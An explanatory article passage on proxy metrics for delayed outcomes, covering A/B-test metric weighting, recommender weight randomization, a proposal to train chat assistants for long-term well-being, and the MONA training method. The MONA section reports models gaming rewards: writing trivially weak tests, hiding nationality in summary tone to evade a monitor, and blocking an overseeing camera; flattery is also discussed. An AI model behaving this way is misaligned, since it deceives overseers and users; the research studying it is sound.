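weights ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects vary together across past tests, and Γ is the part of Σ that relates each metric to the north star. Ω is the noise per user, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. With the values from Chou's main simulation, and both metrics on a common scale, the formula gives the proxy 99% of the weight at 1,000 users per group, 56% at 20,000 and 2% at a million. Chou concludes that a company with a good proxy should run more tests, with fewer users in each.

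### Why only a few weights can be learned

Each past test provides one comparison between short-term effects and the long-term effect. If a company has only one test, in which clicks, shares and retention all rose by 1%, then putting all the weight on clicks, all of it on shares or half on each fits the result equally well. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning the weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long tests as there are short-term metrics to weight, and that many organizations have too few relevant tests.

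Noise raises the number required and can also bias the weights. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its retention will look better, even if the treatment does nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulated tests in which the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between measured effects is then

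(0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

Running more tests of the same size would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.2. Larger tests reduce the noise, and analysts can also estimate how much the noise contributes and subtract it. They can also split each test's users in half at random, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and on retention in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so they no longer create a false relation between the two effects.

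*Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) draws on 153 tests from two short-video platforms, ShareChat and Moj, of which only 58 had conclusive results. The researchers used only 10 of about 100 available metrics because they expected to overfit with more. Adding their learned combination to the north star metric and the best existing proxy detected 25 to 30% more effects than using those two alone. On its own, the learned combination was not significantly better than the best proxy.

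Their choice of training objective also mattered. When they maximized the average strength of evidence across tests, a few very strong results could outweigh cases where the metric contradicted the north star with high confidence. Penalizing such contradictions more heavily avoided them.

Learned weights may also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team starts to optimize for them. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts described a case where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seventh day, but it would then no longer predict day-60 activity in the same way. The experts generally preferred simple measures whose movements they could explain, and found it hard to improve on an early reading of the long-term metric.

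### Randomizing the weights themselves

A platform can get around the shortage of past tests by giving different users different ranking weights. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, did this for 4.5 million users over three weeks. Their recommender predicted nine kinds of behavior, including likes, shares and ending the session. To estimate how new weights would perform, they gave more influence to users whose random weights had been similar:

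estimated value = Σ(wᵢ × rewardᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the probability that the new policy chooses user i's ranking weights, divided by the probability that the randomization chose them. The researchers maximized a conservative lower estimate of this value to avoid favoring ranking weights that scored well by chance on little data.

The number of ranking weights still matters because drawing more weights uniformly makes unusual combinations more common. If a platform draws eight weights uniformly from fixed ranges, only about 17% of users (0.8⁸) get a set with all eight in the middle 80% of their ranges. Jeunen and colleagues recommend bell-shaped distributions around the current values, which provide more data on small changes.

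Even with 4.5 million users, retention was too noisy to guide the search. Its confidence interval included improvements of up to 300%, which no change to a recommender could produce. The researchers therefore used a learned metric of the kind Jeunen and Ustimenko had developed, then compared the new ranking weights with the existing ones in two-week tests. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

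| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned metric improved on both platforms, but retention clearly improved only on B, where each feed had its own ranking weights. The existing weights had already been tuned by hand several times, so large gains were unlikely. "Retention" meant using the app the next day, so neither test shows whether the new weights kept users for months.

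### Chat assistants and well-being

Developers of chat assistants face a similar delay, and they rarely measure the late outcome. In preference training, people compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method works for tasks such as coding, where users can judge success immediately, but not for advice about relationships or hard decisions.

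Their main argument is about credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a result. Benefits such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal appear long after a conversation and are hard to observe. As the delay grows, feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training follows whatever signal is frequent. A user's report of being slightly happier after six months and 1,000 replies reveals little about any one reply, just as a bankruptcy in Gwern's business example reveals little about any one decision. The user's job, health and friends also affect the report.

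The paper's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, and a rater would probably prefer it. But over several weeks, these answers can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, and a rater who sees only a single reply would not penalize this.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it when it disagrees with them. Follow-up surveys days or weeks later could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. For training, the paper suggests three signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

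1. Score each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, and use the predictions as more frequent rewards.
3. Compare whole conversations by their later results, such as how much regret the user reports.

The second signal resembles a surrogate index for conversations and could fail in the same way if a reply affects the user through something the early text does not show. The paper suggests using potential-based shaping to make the reward more frequent, but notes that someone must still specify the long-term goal.

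The authors also address the objection that follow-up data may be biased and intrusive. They say collection should be optional and minimal, and argue that today's proxies also shape long-term outcomes, without any audit. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users can choose the mode and leave it, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

The proposals are untested. A developer could start by randomly assigning volunteers to two versions of an assistant and comparing their well-being months later. The developer would learn which version served them better without assigning credit to individual replies, though people who volunteer and answer surveys may not be typical users.

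Anderson and colleagues cite only indirect evidence of harm. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that their well-being did not improve, which shows a lack of benefit rather than harm. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model too flattering, and journalists have described users whose delusions deepened during long conversations. This evidence makes harm from approval training plausible, but the paper cites no direct test, which would change only the training reward and then track users' well-being.

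### MONA: foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and keep later outcomes out of training altogether. Their concern is that an agent trained on late rewards can learn early steps that corrupt its later evaluation. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

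immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the agent's future rewards, but MONA sets the discount factor γ to zero. This deliberately introduces short-horizon bias and leaves the overseer to look ahead. The agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that increases its reward only at a later step.

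The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward and wrote better code.

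In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

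Both versions received the same rewards in these two tasks, so the difference came from how far ahead each was trained to plan. Those tasks had only two steps each, but the third environment, a small grid world, allowed longer plans. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes gave a higher total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some settings still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

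Approval must not depend on what happens after an action. In one loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and based approval on the copy's decisions. The trained model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. Training assistants on predicted well-being could fail in a similar way, because a predictor fitted to follow-up surveys could reward replies that lead users to give favorable answers, whether or not their lives improve.

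MONA also keeps an agent from learning strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. Because of this drawback, the researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect developers can detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

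MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery also takes a single step, since a pleasing reply can earn approval immediately. To discourage flattery, the overseer would have to recognize that the reply will serve the user badly later, and MONA does not use the later outcome to correct the overseer's mistakes.
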